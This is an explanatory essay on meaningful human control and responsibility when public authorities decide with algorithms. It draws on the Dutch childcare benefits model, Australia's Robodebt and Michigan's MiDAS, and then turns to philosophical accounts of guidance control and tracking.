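# Meaningful human control and moral responsibility when governments decide with AI

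## What changes when a public authority decides with an algorithm?

Algorithmic governance is public authorities' use of rule-based software, machine learning or AI agents to make, prepare or select decisions about people. Benefits offices use such systems to calculate entitlements and look for fraud, and tax, immigration and police authorities use them for similar work. An official who applies a rule to the person in front of her has some discretion, meaning a lawful freedom to choose how the rule applies to that case. When the rule is built into software, programmers and managers make many of those choices in advance for every claimant.

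When the result is wrong, it can be hard to say who should explain it and whether anyone deserves blame. *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022) studies this difficulty through the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm helped select families whom the authorities then wrongly pursued for fraud. Much of the debate since has been about meaningful human control, the kind of control over a system that makes it fair to hold someone responsible for what the system does.

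### Four arrangements

In full automation, software makes the whole decision. A claimant fills in an online form, and a program checks income and household size against the rules, then pays or refuses the claim without any official looking at the case. The software can be simple. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the platforms that Florida, Texas and California used to determine benefits eligibility, where caseworkers often reviewed sample outputs before the results became final. These systems did not learn from data. They mostly failed because somebody had coded a rule incorrectly or distorted the policy when turning it into code. Even a correctly coded rule can do harm. For example, a rule that refuses a benefit after six months without work may deny it to women on maternity leave.

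In other cases, an official still makes the decision, and the system supplies a score or a recommendation. For example, a caseworker might open a claim for housing support and see a risk score of 83 out of 100 beside it, but she can still grant the claim. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania works this way in child protection, rating families from 1 to 20 for the risk of abuse or neglect.

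A third use is to select cases for inspection. People who claim Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record of December 2025, describes a machine-learning classifier that estimates how likely a request is to be fraudulent. Staff receive the high-risk requests mixed with a control group, review the available information and approve or decline each one. They see no risk rating and are not told that the model sent them the case. The department describes this as a precaution against bias. The department approves other requests automatically.

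The department says that this involves no automated decision-making, which is fair as far as refusals by the model are concerned. But the model helps determine whose request an official examines and who has to wait. People it flags who are then approved by an official get their money a median of one day later than those approved automatically. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion, and reports that the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as a random sample. That ratio does not measure how many honest people the model flags. If one in twenty randomly sampled requests were fraudulent, about three in twenty flagged requests would be, and the other seventeen would come from people who had done nothing wrong.

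Finally, AI agents carry out several steps in a row. If a parent told a government agent that she had lost her job, it might fetch her tax and family records, work out which benefits she could claim, fill in the forms and request a missing document. Estonia's Bürokratt is an early step toward such agents. It began as a hand-coded chatbot, and its developers are adding a language model that can query government databases on a citizen's behalf. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that when an agent is used, there may be no single moment of decision for an official to review, so supervision has to happen while the system is running.

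How well anyone can explain a result afterwards depends largely on the technology, as well as on the arrangement. Rystrøm and colleagues sort the technology into five classes. Experts can read hand-coded rules and inspect "glass-box" models such as the regression behind the Allegheny score. With "black-box" models such as deep neural networks, they can only test behaviour from outside. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, add a further difficulty because an outside company has usually trained them on data the authority never sees. Agents usually build on general-purpose models and so have the same problem. A caseworker may see the same number on her screen whether it comes from a readable formula or from a network that nobody can fully interpret.

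### How much governments use these systems

The best official count comes from the United States, where most federal agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. For 2025 they listed 3,611 uses, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the total was 69 per cent higher than in 2024. Some of the increase comes from changes in reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* explains that NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it began to list research projects. At the Social Security Administration, 17 uses support service delivery and benefits processing.

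Agencies classed 445 uses, about 12 per cent, as "high-impact", a label that brings extra safeguards. A use qualifies if the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that this is hard to establish when a system informs a human who then decides, and that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the process at all. Her objection matters when AI scores or selects cases, because an agency can always say that the caseworker's own judgement was the principal basis.

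Britain publishes fewer entries but more detail on each. Its central government bodies must describe their algorithmic tools in a public register. The register held 59 records in May 2025, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site. Neither country's total measures how many people the systems affect. The Universal Credit model, for example, counts as one record out of 125. The American inventory also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and it lets other agencies report routine office uses, such as transcribing meetings, as a group.

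### Who decides what

A caseworker's decision is the last in a long series. In a typical benefits system, the work divides roughly as follows.

| Who | What they decide |
|---|---|
| Legislators | Who is entitled to what, how harsh the penalties are, and whether the authority may automate |
| Ministers and agency heads | Whether to adopt a system, for what purpose and with how many staff |
| Procurement officers | Which supplier to hire, and what access to code and test results to demand |
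| Developers and suppliers | Which data the model learns from, what it predicts and what appears on the official's screen |
| System owners inside the authority | The score at which a case counts as high-risk, and when to retrain the model or switch it off |
| Team managers | How many cases a caseworker must clear, and how they treat staff who overrule the system |
| Caseworkers | The individual case, if the arrangement leaves it to them |
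| Auditors, ombudsmen and courts | Whether the system or a decision was lawful and sound |
| Claimants | What to disclose, and whether to appeal |

One body can fill several of these rows. The Department for Work and Pensions reports no third-party involvement in its advances model and names the head of its Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service as the senior responsible owner. American agencies rely more on outsiders. Contractors were involved in 72 per cent of the fully deployed uses for which Brookings could find the information. When many people each contribute a little, it is hard to determine who was responsible for what, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

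### What "responsible" can mean

Some of the confusion comes from the word "responsible". Suppose an official wrongly declines a man's request for an advance, and the man cannot pay his rent. The question "Who was responsible?" can have at least six different meanings.

The first is cause. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which builds on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. By this test, the analyst who set the threshold, the caseworker and a typing error in the man's file may each be a cause, but being a cause does not in itself imply blame.

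Responsibility can also mean a role or task that goes with a position. Porter and colleagues hold that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available and compatible with the person's other duties. A caseworker who is told to examine every flagged request carefully and also to clear sixty a day has a badly designed role, even if she makes no mistakes.

Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to those entitled to ask. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), calls this accountability and describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must account for its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Blameworthiness requires more than answerability; according to Porter and colleagues, a person deserves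 blame for the lost rent only if they helped to cause it through a voluntary act or omission, could have foreseen it, and fell short of a moral duty or a proper standard of care.

Legal liability follows its own rules. To succeed in negligence, a claimant has to show that someone owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused their harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong without doing anything wrong itself. In public law, which Porter and colleagues do not address, a court can set aside an unlawful refusal without finding that anyone deserves blame.

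All these kinds of responsibility except role responsibility concern something that has already happened. There is also a forward-looking duty, which Sattlegger and colleagues take from the political philosopher Robert Goodin, to see to it that a particular outcome comes about. Whoever has this duty must make sure that a process is in place to produce the outcome, check from time to time that it still works as expected, and change it when it does not. The owner of a fraud model must therefore look for honest claimants among the people it flags, whether or not anyone has complained.

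People are often responsible in one of these senses but not in another. A minister may have to answer to parliament for the refused advance despite never having heard of the claimant and deserving no blame. The analyst may have caused the error while doing the job exactly as instructed, and may not personally owe the claimant an explanation.

### When blame is fair

Philosophers generally set three conditions for blaming an individual, which Sattlegger and colleagues adapt to government systems. The person must be a moral agent, able to understand the moral significance of her actions and to act accordingly. She must have had freedom and control, meaning that nobody coerced her and she could have acted differently in a way that mattered to the outcome. She must also have known enough to be aware of the likely consequences. Philosophers disagree about how much she must have known. According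 to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, some require that a person be aware of acting wrongly, while for others it may be enough that she could have noticed the features that made the act wrong.

Suppose the caseworker has little information beyond the figure of 83. She is clearly a moral agent, but her knowledge is limited because she cannot tell which facts produced the number, how often claims with such a score turn out to be genuine, or whether the man's record contains a mistake. American judges have been in a similar position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) reports that judges who used risk scores in sentencing did not fully understand how the algorithm calculated them, partly because it was proprietary.

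The official has the formal power to overrule the score, but to have real control she also needs a reason to use it. Jeroen van den Hoven, who co-wrote *Designing for Responsibility*, has argued that an official in her position may not have one. If the system supplies both the facts and the logic that connects them, she has no independent grounds for contesting its output, and so cannot justify departing from it when she makes the decision.

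The argument depends on the caseworker having little to go on besides the score. If she can read the whole file and telephone the claimant, she has grounds of her own, and she may well deserve blame if she then follows a score that the file plainly contradicts. The officials who review Universal Credit advances are better placed, because they examine the evidence and never see the score. They can justify a refusal, but they cannot tell the claimant why the department checked this request and let another through.

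Ignorance does not always excuse officials either. Van den Hoven holds that they should act on such a system's output only after inquiring whether the system is acceptable, and that the effort they put into this inquiry should be proportionate to the harm an error could do. A single caseworker with a queue of claims cannot test a classifier on thousands of past cases, so most of the inquiry has to fall to people with the access and time for it. But Porter and colleagues warn that blame tends to fall on the human closest to the harm, whose failure to step in is easiest to see.

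### Why government is a special case

Banks and insurers also score people, and much of the above applies to them, but a public authority can take money from people, deport them or lock them up. Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025) argue in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act* that because the state has a monopoly on coercive power, it must meet a higher standard of justification than a private company. People also can't turn to another benefits office after a refusal, as they can try another bank if they distrust one bank's credit model. An appeal, and an official who can explain the refusal, give claimants some of the protection that competition gives customers.

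The third difference is that an algorithm can make it harder for government to explain its decisions to voters. Voters elect a parliament, which delegates authority to ministers, who delegate it to agencies and their staff. Each is supposed to explain its decisions to whoever gave it authority. Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008), in *Does Public Accountability Work?*, call this the "democratic chain of delegation". It works only if each link can get a real explanation from the one below. If a department cannot say why its software flagged a claimant, its minister cannot explain the flag to parliament. Where a supplier designed the system, the explanation may have to come from a company that parliament did not appoint and voters cannot remove.

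Public registers help, but Bovens argues that transparency does not amount to accountability until a specific forum examines the information disclosed. The disclosures are also incomplete. The Department for Work and Pensions names the owner of its advances model and tells claimants that they can appeal in the usual way, but it withholds the model's architecture, its training data and how often it runs, under a section of the Freedom of Information Act that protects law enforcement. In the United States, the White House budget office (OMB) requires agencies to report whether they tested each deployed high-impact use beforehand, whether they trained its operators to interpret the output, and whether the people affected can appeal (*Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, 2025). Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the entries for these uses lacked some of the required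 information on risk.

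## What happened when automated government decisions went wrong, and who answered for it?

The best documented failures of automated government decisions come from the Netherlands, Australia and the American state of Michigan. In each place, an authority used software to look for people who had been overpaid, and demanded repayment from many who owed little or nothing. Officials' involvement varied considerably. Dutch officials reviewed every application a model selected. Australian officials largely stopped checking the debts a formula produced, and in Michigan a computer made some fraud findings alone and others with staff involved.

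### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Netherlands reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96 per cent for low-income households, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). It pays in advance and settles the exact amount after the year ends, so a parent who earned more than expected has to pay some of it back. The tax authority's benefits department used a risk classification model to decide which new applications and changes an official should examine before payment. It also used the model for rent benefit. The department used the model from April 2013 to November 2019, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter in which the junior finance minister explained the model to parliament.

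Once a month the model gave every pending application a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that it contained an error. Staff had trained it on thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect, and the more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher it scored. The model used several dozen indicators, such as income, benefit debts, the number of children and the distance between home and childcare. Data analysts and enforcement staff picked the indicators based on past experience, according to a later letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Training then set the weights and cut-offs. For example, a distance of more than ten kilometres might add to the score because past applications of that kind had contained more errors. Most applications scored close to 0, and the average was 0.05.

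One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, whatever the person's actual nationality. People with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The ministry says the indicator was included because a criminal group had recently brought people from Bulgaria to claim benefits in their names, and because staff had found that foreign applicants made more mistakes.

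In its July 2020 investigation report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found the use of the nationality indicator unlawful and discriminatory. Nationality is relevant to entitlement because foreigners must live in the country lawfully to receive the benefit. But a Polish mother registered with a Dutch municipality has the same right to it as a Dutch mother, and the indicator still counted against her. The regulator pointed out that an indicator combining nationality with residence status would have been less intrusive and predicted entitlement better. The department removed nationality from the childcare model in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors.

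The number of applications the department selected depended on how many officials were free to review them. According to Sattlegger and colleagues, it selected every application that scored above 0.8, plus the 30 to 100 highest-scoring applications below that, and automatically approved the rest. A staff member described a simpler rule to the regulator, in which reviewers received the 100 highest-scoring applications. That cannot have been the rule throughout, because the benefits agency's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (Dienst Toeslagen, 2024), counts about 26,000 selected childcare applications over the life of the model, or about 325 a month.

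An official then checked each selected application against the law, and only the official could reduce or stop the benefit. Accounts differ on what these officials saw. Sattlegger and colleagues write that the officials saw only the total score, and they fault the developers and managers who should have equipped the officials to judge. According to the ministry's letter, the officials knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection. The regulator established only that they could not see which indicators had produced the score. If the ministry is right, a high score cannot have swayed the officials, although they presumably knew that the department had selected these applications for checking.

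The agency's study compares 600 childcare applications that the model had selected with 600 that the department had picked because the amounts were high. In the model's cases, officials wrote to 448 applicants for evidence and received no complete answer from 221, but sent reminders to only 71 of those. The agency faults officials for not sending a reminder, because they then went straight on to reduce or stop the benefit. In the comparison group, they reminded only 14 of 197 people. Across the childcare and rent samples, officials telephoned the applicant or a third party in only about 12 per cent of the model's cases and 7 per cent of the others.

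Dienst Toeslagen concludes that there is no sign that officials treated people more harshly when the model had selected them. Two outside professors validated the sample and its results, but the study did not examine whether the model had picked the right people or whether officials had decided correctly. It describes a review that gave few people a second chance, whether or not the model had selected them.

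Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the selected applications. This rate is weak evidence that the model worked well, because the ministry admits that officials wrongly corrected benefits when an applicant had not sent in documents or the department had failed to record them properly. The department also used the reviewed cases as new training examples, so a wrongful correction could make the model more likely to select similar families, although staff also added some randomly chosen applications to the training data.

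### What the model did not do

Families lost much of the money because of the law on recovering benefits and the way the tax authority applied it. According to Amnesty International, a missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own share was enough for the authority to reclaim everything the family had received. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. Poorer families often had to repay the most because they had received larger benefits.

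The authority also had a separate operation against organised fraud, which often started from a suspicion about a childcare provider. In this operation, officials searched their databases by nationality. In one case, an alert about 120 to 150 people led them to decide, without using the model, to investigate all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

Most victims seem to have got into trouble by some route other than the model. The model selected more than 80,000 people for checks on childcare or rent benefit, and the government has recognised about 5,500 of them as victims of the scandal. By June 2021 the government had already paid 19,000 parents compensation of €30,000 or more. Amnesty International, in its report on the model, calls it a "small but important" aspect of the affair.

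It mattered partly because of whom it selected. The department looked at the thousand highest scores in late 2019 and found that single parents, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes below €20,000 were over-represented. An analysis the government sent to the Tweede Kamer in April 2022 found much the same. These families could face the largest demands for a small mistake. For new applicants, the check could also delay payment by up to several months, which the ministry accepts could cause financial difficulty.

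### Who knew, and who answered in The Hague

A deputy national ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator in 2013. After the department explained its reasons, the deputy ombudsman concluded that its risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. In 2017 the National Ombudsman found that the department had been disproportionately harsh to parents. That July, the tax authority told the data protection regulator that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. The department's director withdrew that statement in April 2019.

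Inside the department, staff evaluated the model's technical performance and financial yield. The ministry concedes that they thought too little about its purpose and overall results. Fairness also had little to do with the decision to stop using the model. The department set it aside in November 2019 because it needed the reviewers for a backlog of objections and complaints. Management withdrew the model permanently in July 2020 because nobody had properly described the privacy risks in an impact assessment. Management approved such an assessment in March 2021, sixteen months after the model was last used.

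A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the families had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the whole cabinet resigned the following month. The ministers stayed on as caretakers, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte went on to lead the next government. Every parent whom the tax authority had wrongly accused of fraud was to receive at least €30,000, but the scheme soon ran into delays. Prosecutors announced in January 2021 that they would not open a criminal investigation into the authority. The data protection regulator fined it €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. According to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, the regulator addressed the fine to the finance minister as head of the tax authority, so the money came out of public funds.

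A second parliamentary inquiry examined the model in 2024, more than four years after it went out of use. The inquiry criticised the model for lacking statistically relevant risk indicators and any correction for bias, and found that the department had spread unlawfully processed data and risk scores.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran without machine learning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, traced it to a proposal by the Department of Human Services. The minister for social services put the proposal forward as a budget measure in 2015. The scheme aimed to recover benefit overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, and the department relied heavily on a calculation called income averaging.

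Australian working-age benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office supplied the department with income for longer periods, usually a whole year. A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she claimed. If she truthfully reported no income for those fortnights, the calculation shows a debt that does not exist. The method gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits work irregular hours or for only part of the year.

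The department had used such comparisons before, but mainly as a reason to investigate. An officer who saw a mismatch could ask the employer for pay records and work out what the person had earned and when. Under Robodebt, the department instead wrote to the person, asking them to explain the difference online. If they did not answer, or could no longer find payslips that might be five years old, the system could calculate the debt from the average. The claimant then had to disprove the debt without an official first having to establish it.

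The scheme also had no legal basis, because the legislation required the department to use a person's actual income for each fortnight. Government lawyers had pointed this out in 2014, before the scheme began. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews benefit decisions, set aside individual debts based on averaging. The department did not appeal, and it kept using the method for everyone else. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA, but the government kept the scheme going until November 2019.

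The commission traced the legal doubts from one office to the next. InQueensland's *Gross betrayal, dishonesty and collusion* (2023) quotes its findings on Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer at Human Services. She had learned that the arguments for averaging were weak and carried substantial legal risk, but she did not tell the department's executives how great that risk was or that they needed independent advice. The commission's explanation was that "she knew that such advice was unwanted by them". Unlike the Dutch reviewers, Musolino had information about the system, but she worked for people who preferred not to receive it.

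Renée Leon headed the department when the first test case reached the Federal Court. The department dropped the debt of the claimant, a nurse named Madeleine Masterton, before the court could rule on the method. The commission found that some of Leon's actions in the case were "designed to avoid public and political scrutiny of the scheme". But Leon told the commission that she had urged the responsible minister, Stuart Robert, to end the programme and that he had at first dismissed the idea.

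Robert continued to defend the scheme in public. According to the Goulburn Post, the commission found that he had cited statistics on the accuracy of the debts "which he knew could not be right". It did not accept that loyalty to cabinet excused this, since nothing compels a minister to make statements he knows to be false. Robert replied that he had worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme down. The commission also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who had taken the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejected the finding.

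Holmes had expected to learn how such an unreliable method became government policy. In the preface to her report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she writes that she also found little interest in whether the scheme was legal, hardly any thought for its effect on claimants, and "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal its lack of a legal foundation.

### What Australia paid and whom it punished

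A second claimant, Deanna Amato, took her case to the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that it had no legal basis for her debt. That month it also stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts. It had claimed about A$1.76 billion in total. The New Daily (2023) reports that it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

In 2020 the government settled a class action brought on behalf of the victims. News reports value the settlement at A$1.2 billion or A$1.8 billion, depending on how they count the debts the government cancelled. Most of either sum was money people had never owed. Compensation on top of that was A$112 million, or less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 victims. The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 called the scheme a massive failure of public administration.

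The victims' lawyers went back to court, arguing that new evidence from the Royal Commission showed officials had known the scheme was unlawful. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Without an inquiry that could compel witnesses and obtain internal legal advice, the victims would have had great difficulty showing what officials knew.

Holmes also referred several people to other bodies in a sealed chapter of her report. The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of federal officials, found in September 2024 that twelve current and former public servants had breached the code of conduct 97 times between them. It named two of them, Leon and her predecessor as head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. Both had already left the public service, so it could not discipline them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first decided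 not to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it. After its inspector criticised how it had reached that decision, it reconsidered and opened an investigation in February 2025.

### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. A federal appeals court described the procedure in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). When MiDAS found a discrepancy, such as one between a claim and an employer's wage report, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could determine by itself that the claimant had committed fraud.

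Michigan charged penalties of four times the amount in dispute, the highest in the United States, and the agency collected them from people's wages and tax refunds. Government Technology reports that some of those it accused faced demands for tens of thousands of dollars.

Between late 2013 and mid-2015 the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. The state later reviewed some of these, all decided by the computer alone, and found that the system had been wrong in 93 per cent, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The following year the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency turned to about 28,000 further cases that the computer had identified but in which staff had taken some part. Interim results in the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) show that it had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872,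 or 47.5 per cent.

It is safer to conclude that a great many wrong accusations stood even when staff were involved than that their involvement halved the error rate. Staff involvement may explain part of the difference, but the agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. It is also unclear what "some level of staff involvement" amounted to.

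In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter and so concluded that the person had worked in weeks for which they claimed benefit. The Australian mistake was the same, except that it averaged income over a year. Averaging was the agency's established practice, so an employee who followed the rules would have repeated the error. The federal Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

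The other reversals had more to do with gaps in the file. In 15 per cent, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information, and in 7.5 per cent it had received information after the original decision but had not considered it. In a further 5 per cent, more than 300 cases, there had been no overpayment, so there could be no finding of fraud. An official could have seen this by checking the amount.

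Some claimants whose fraud findings were reversed may have claimed benefit while working. Where the agency had averaged wages, it reversed the finding unless the employer supplied a week-by-week record, and employers often failed to. But the agency had accused these claimants of fraud and penalized them without evidence that could support the accusation.

### Who knew, and who answered in Michigan

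According to records described by Government Technology, officials should have known of a problem with the system's data more than a year before August 2015, when they stopped letting the system decide fraud cases alone. One suspected cause was the transfer of records from a thirty-year-old mainframe, but the agency would neither confirm nor deny this.

Judges upheld the finding of fraud in only 8 per cent of appeals, according to a February 2016 audit cited in Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so this figure alone does not give the error rate for all accusations. But losing more than nine out of ten appeals should also have warned the agency to examine how it made the original decisions.

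Many people never appealed. According to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), a second audit found that the agency needed to explain better to people why it was accusing them. Those who did not receive proper notice could easily miss the deadline to appeal. Those who did appeal joined a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, as FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports, although it had started to grow before MiDAS came into use. A representative of claimants complained that people took time off work for hearings, only to find that their cases had been dismissed.

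After August 2015 the agency kept MiDAS but required trained staff to make every finding of fraud. In 2017 it announced a review of its leadership and brought in a new senior deputy director from Utah. By May of that year it had paid $722,093 in refunds from the second review. It owed refunds in only 13 per cent of the cases it had reversed, partly because it often had not yet collected the penalty.

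Claimants also sued individual agency officials and companies that had helped to build or run the system, including Fast Enterprises and SAS, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. In 2019 the appeals court allowed the claim that officials had denied them due process to proceed, but it did not hold anyone liable.

The claim against the state itself got further. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that people could sue the state for damages when it took their property without due process, even though no statute gave them that right. The state settled for $20 million later that year, so taxpayers bore the cost, as they did in Australia.

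### Control, knowledge and consequences

In all three cases, the people who could have changed the system were senior to those who handled individual claims, and in Australia and Michigan, many claims had no person handling them. The table shows who had control, who had reason to know of the problem, and what happened to them and to the people they had accused.

| Case | Who had control | Who knew, or had reason to | Who bore the consequences |
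|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Analysts and enforcement staff chose the indicators; managers set the review procedure; ministers and parliament made the recovery law | A deputy ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator in 2013; the department knew what its own model contained | Families faced demands of up to tens of thousands of euros; the cabinet resigned; the finance ministry paid a fine; prosecutors opened no criminal investigation |
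| Robodebt | Ministers proposed and defended the scheme; senior officials designed and ran it | Government lawyers from 2014; senior officials and ministers at various points before November 2019 | 381,000 people paid money that the state later had to refund; public funds covered the settlements; the Public Service Commission found that twelve officials had breached the code of conduct, but some had already left the service |
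| MiDAS | Agency managers approved wage averaging and let the system decide alone; suppliers helped to build it | Managers, from data problems in 2014 and from lost appeals | Claimants lost wages and tax refunds; the state paid $20 million; the agency changed part of its leadership |

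## What makes human control "meaningful"?

Dutch officials reviewed every application that the childcare model selected, and staff in Michigan took part in thousands of fraud findings that their agency later reversed. Most of these people could do little about how the systems worked. The phrase "meaningful human control" is meant to distinguish merely being present from having the kind of control that makes it fair to hold someone responsible for the result.

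### Where the phrase comes from

Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 when he called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, trace the idea to two premises. The first is that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and the second is that a person who presses "fire" at a computer's signal without understanding the situation has no real control.

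Many governments quickly welcomed the phrase. It allowed for some automation in weapons, people without technical training could understand it, and diplomats could use it without first agreeing on what "autonomy" means. Roff and Moyes (2021) use "meaningful" mainly to signal that states still have to define the concept together. They also name some things that support human control. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* lists these as reliable technology, transparent systems, accurate information for users, time to intervene, and mechanisms for accountability.

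Wood (2026) notes that weapons negotiators at the UN now prefer "context-appropriate human judgment and control" to "meaningful human control". Researchers have since applied the older phrase to medicine, driverless cars and recruitment. Abbink and colleagues see two ideals in it, that individuals should stay in control and responsible inside complex technical systems, and that society should keep some control over the direction of technology. Both ideals are at stake when a government uses such a system.

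The most influential theory of meaningful human control is in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They wrote it because policymakers and designers had adopted the principle without a detailed account of what it meant, so they could not derive rules or design guidelines from it.

### Why a person in the loop is not enough

In many systems a person is "in the loop", meaning that she takes part in each decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that this does not amount to control. She may be able to influence only part of the process, and not the most important part. A Dutch reviewer could reduce a family's benefit, but she could not change the indicators used to select the family for review. A person in the loop may also lack information or options, for example if her only task is to press a button when a light comes on.

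A person whose choice determines the outcome may still lack the right kind of control. She may be unable to respond well in the circumstances, or may not know what the system can and cannot do. For example, an official may have full power to stop a payment but not know how often the data behind it are wrong.

Some forms of legal liability require little more than causing the harm, but criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government can name an official as responsible even if she has none of these. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming her would then be unfair, and that a court might well refuse to do it.

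### Guidance control

They turn to the philosophy of free will to work out what the right kind of control is. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for what they do even if earlier causes fully explain it. This view suits a theory about machines because it makes responsibility depend on how a decision comes about. If responsibility instead required some special human power to escape causation, handing any part of a decision to a device might destroy that responsibility.

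The American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an influential version of this view in 1998. They argued that a person is responsible for an action if she has "guidance control" over it, and that this control has two parts.

The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons. If there were strong reasons to act differently, the process would have to lead the person to recognise them and act on them in a wide enough range of circumstances. A man with severe agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs help and accept that he ought to go out, but his phobia stops him, so he does not deserve the blame that an indifferent neighbour would.

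The process must also be the person's own, in the sense that she has taken responsibility for it. She must believe, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or resent her for them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because she knew it was random when she chose to rely on it. The condition excludes people who act under brainwashing or subliminal manipulation because, even if their behaviour responds to reasons, those reasons are someone else's.

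Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory from the mind to technology. If a benefits agency acts through software, they would treat the software as part of the process by which the agency's people act, and judge the whole arrangement by the standard Fischer and Ravizza apply to one person's mind. An efficient system that cannot respond to reasons then resembles the phobia. It produces behaviour, and may serve a good purpose most of the time, without the kind of control that grounds responsibility.

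### Nozick's test

To explain what it takes for a system to "respond" to something, they borrow from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who was trying to explain what separates knowledge from a lucky true belief. In an example they adapt, a tennis fan sees Federer serving for the match against Nadal at Wimbledon, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final. Play later resumed and Federer did win. The fan had good grounds for his belief, and it is true, but he does not know that Federer won, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

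Nozick therefore required more of knowledge than a true belief. He also required that the person would not believe the claim if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. He called this tracking, since the belief follows the facts as a thermometer follows the temperature.

A system with a good record can still fail the test, because the test depends on what the system would do in other circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies very well. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The Dutch nationality indicator had a similar fault, because entitlement depended on lawful residence, not nationality.

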